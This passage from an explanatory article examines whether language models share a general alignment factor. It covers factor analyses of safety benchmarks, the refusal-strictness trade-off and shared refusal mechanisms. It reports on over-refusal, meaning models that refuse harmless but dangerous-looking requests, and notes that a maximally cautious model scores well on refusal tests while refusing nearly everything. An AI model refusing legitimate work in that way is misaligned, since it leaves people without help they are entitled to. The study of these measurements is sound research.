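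Plisiecki and colleagues looked instead at which questions correlated with PC1. Models at one end tended to agree with statements about inner experience, such as bodily sensations and distress, and models at the other tended to give socially desirable answers. When asked to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with one another on many of the questions about inner experience. The researchers conclude that PC1 partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself, and they caution against taking the scores at face value as measures of human traits. Their method may also have enlarged PC1, because they scored each questionnaire by its own first factor, and a response habit that affects every question is likely to be the first factor of each questionnaire.

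Models from the same developer can score very differently on this component, so a company-wide policy on how models should talk about themselves can't fully explain the differences. Scores across all 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

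The largest dispute over a general factor of alignment comes from a study with far more models, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight existing safety benchmarks and had complete scores for 134 of them. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with *item response theory*, which weights questions by difficulty and by how well they separate strong from weak test-takers, and then analysed the eight abilities.

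A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance but fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32 (values below 0.06 count as a close fit). Three factors explained 77 percent. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors. Another version, based on principal components, kept two, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that it tends to keep too few. Petrova and Burden used this second version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion.

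The first factor is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward a model for refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlates with the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. The second factor is truthfulness, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the third factor contextual harm.

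The third factor may come partly from the scoring method. It rests on AdvBench, which tests refusal of plainly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which searches answers for set phrases. AdvBench would seem to belong with the other refusal tests, so the shared scoring method may plausibly explain why it shares a factor with the health questions instead. If a scoring method can create a factor for two benchmarks, using one judge to score 37 behaviours could contribute to a factor across them.

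The average correlation among the three refusal benchmarks is −0.18 as scored, but 0.78 after reversing OR-Bench-Hard. Reversal changes neither the models' answers nor the eigenvalues, so PC1 explains at least 85 percent of the variance either way. With the reversed scores, the three benchmarks look like a textbook general factor, but a model at the top of it refuses nearly everything. A high score is good on every benchmark under the original scoring, but no model can easily do well on all three.

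Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours all reward caution, candour or restraint, and none tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. According to the leaderboard's notes, a very cautious model might refuse legitimate requests, and the ideal is "appropriate calibration, not maximum refusal". Adding a few tests of unnecessary refusal would probably weaken the positive manifold, just as adding intellectual traits to a list of moral ones changes the first component of a set of trait vectors.

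The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used mostly short, single questions and older or smaller models, while Petrova and Burden used long conversations and mostly leading models. Under realistic pressure, the better models may be both safer and more discriminating, which would weaken the trade-off. But the correlation of 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness is hard to reconcile with alignment being a single quantity, because refusing dangerous requests and telling the truth are both central to alignment.

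### From many models to one

Even a perfectly general factor among models would only describe how models differ from one another. Zhang, Patel and colleagues, who ran the simulation of noisy refusals, use this kind of evidence to infer what happens inside a model. They collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their minimum of 3 for treating the data as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism" and don't learn a separate circuit for each topic.

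The eigenvalues don't support the conclusion, though it may be right. The first eigenvalue would also dominate if every model had 18 separate refusal circuits, one for each category of harm, and each developer trained all 18 equally thoroughly. Models from thorough developers would refuse everything and models from lax ones would refuse little, so the categories would correlate strongly. The 61 model configurations tested also come from only five families. Many are the same model run at different randomness settings, although the researchers repeated the analysis with the 16 base models alone. On a second set of prompts the ratio was only 3.31, which they describe as borderline.

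Zhang, Patel and colleagues also cite experiments that trace refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Those experiments are the right kind of evidence about mechanisms because they intervene on a model, and they would be just as strong if the eigenvalues had been different. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments, also on individual models, suggested that different harms depend on partly overlapping sets of weights, rather than on one mechanism or 18 separate ones.

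A general factor across models can have a real common cause that lies outside the models. If a developer's budget for safety work raises every score, the budget is a common cause. A one-factor statistical model would fit the scores, and they would be uncorrelated among developers with equal budgets. But no single model would contain a general factor that an engineer could find or adjust. Psychologists face the same problem, because a factor that describes differences among people need not correspond to a process within any one person. Unlike a model, though, a person has no developer who could have trained each ability separately.

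Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators might test fewer behaviours and use them as proxies for the rest, that a general score might predict untested behaviours, and that training on one property may transfer to others. The first two uses only require the correlations to hold for new models. Either budget or a shared mechanism could make them hold, though budget might stop doing so if a developer trained on the proxies alone. The third use requires a shared mechanism inside the model, and scores from 24 finished models can't provide evidence of one.

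Plisiecki and colleagues suggest experiments on open models whose developers have kept checkpoints from training, and the same design would work for alignment scores. A researcher could start from one checkpoint, train copies of it on honesty data, privacy data or data about shutdown, and score every copy on all 37 behaviours. As with the transfer table for honesty, caution and fairness, if each copy improved on all the behaviours in proportion to their loadings on PC1, that would point to a shared mechanism. PC1 could still explain 60 percent of the variance among finished models even if each copy improved only on the behaviours it was trained on.
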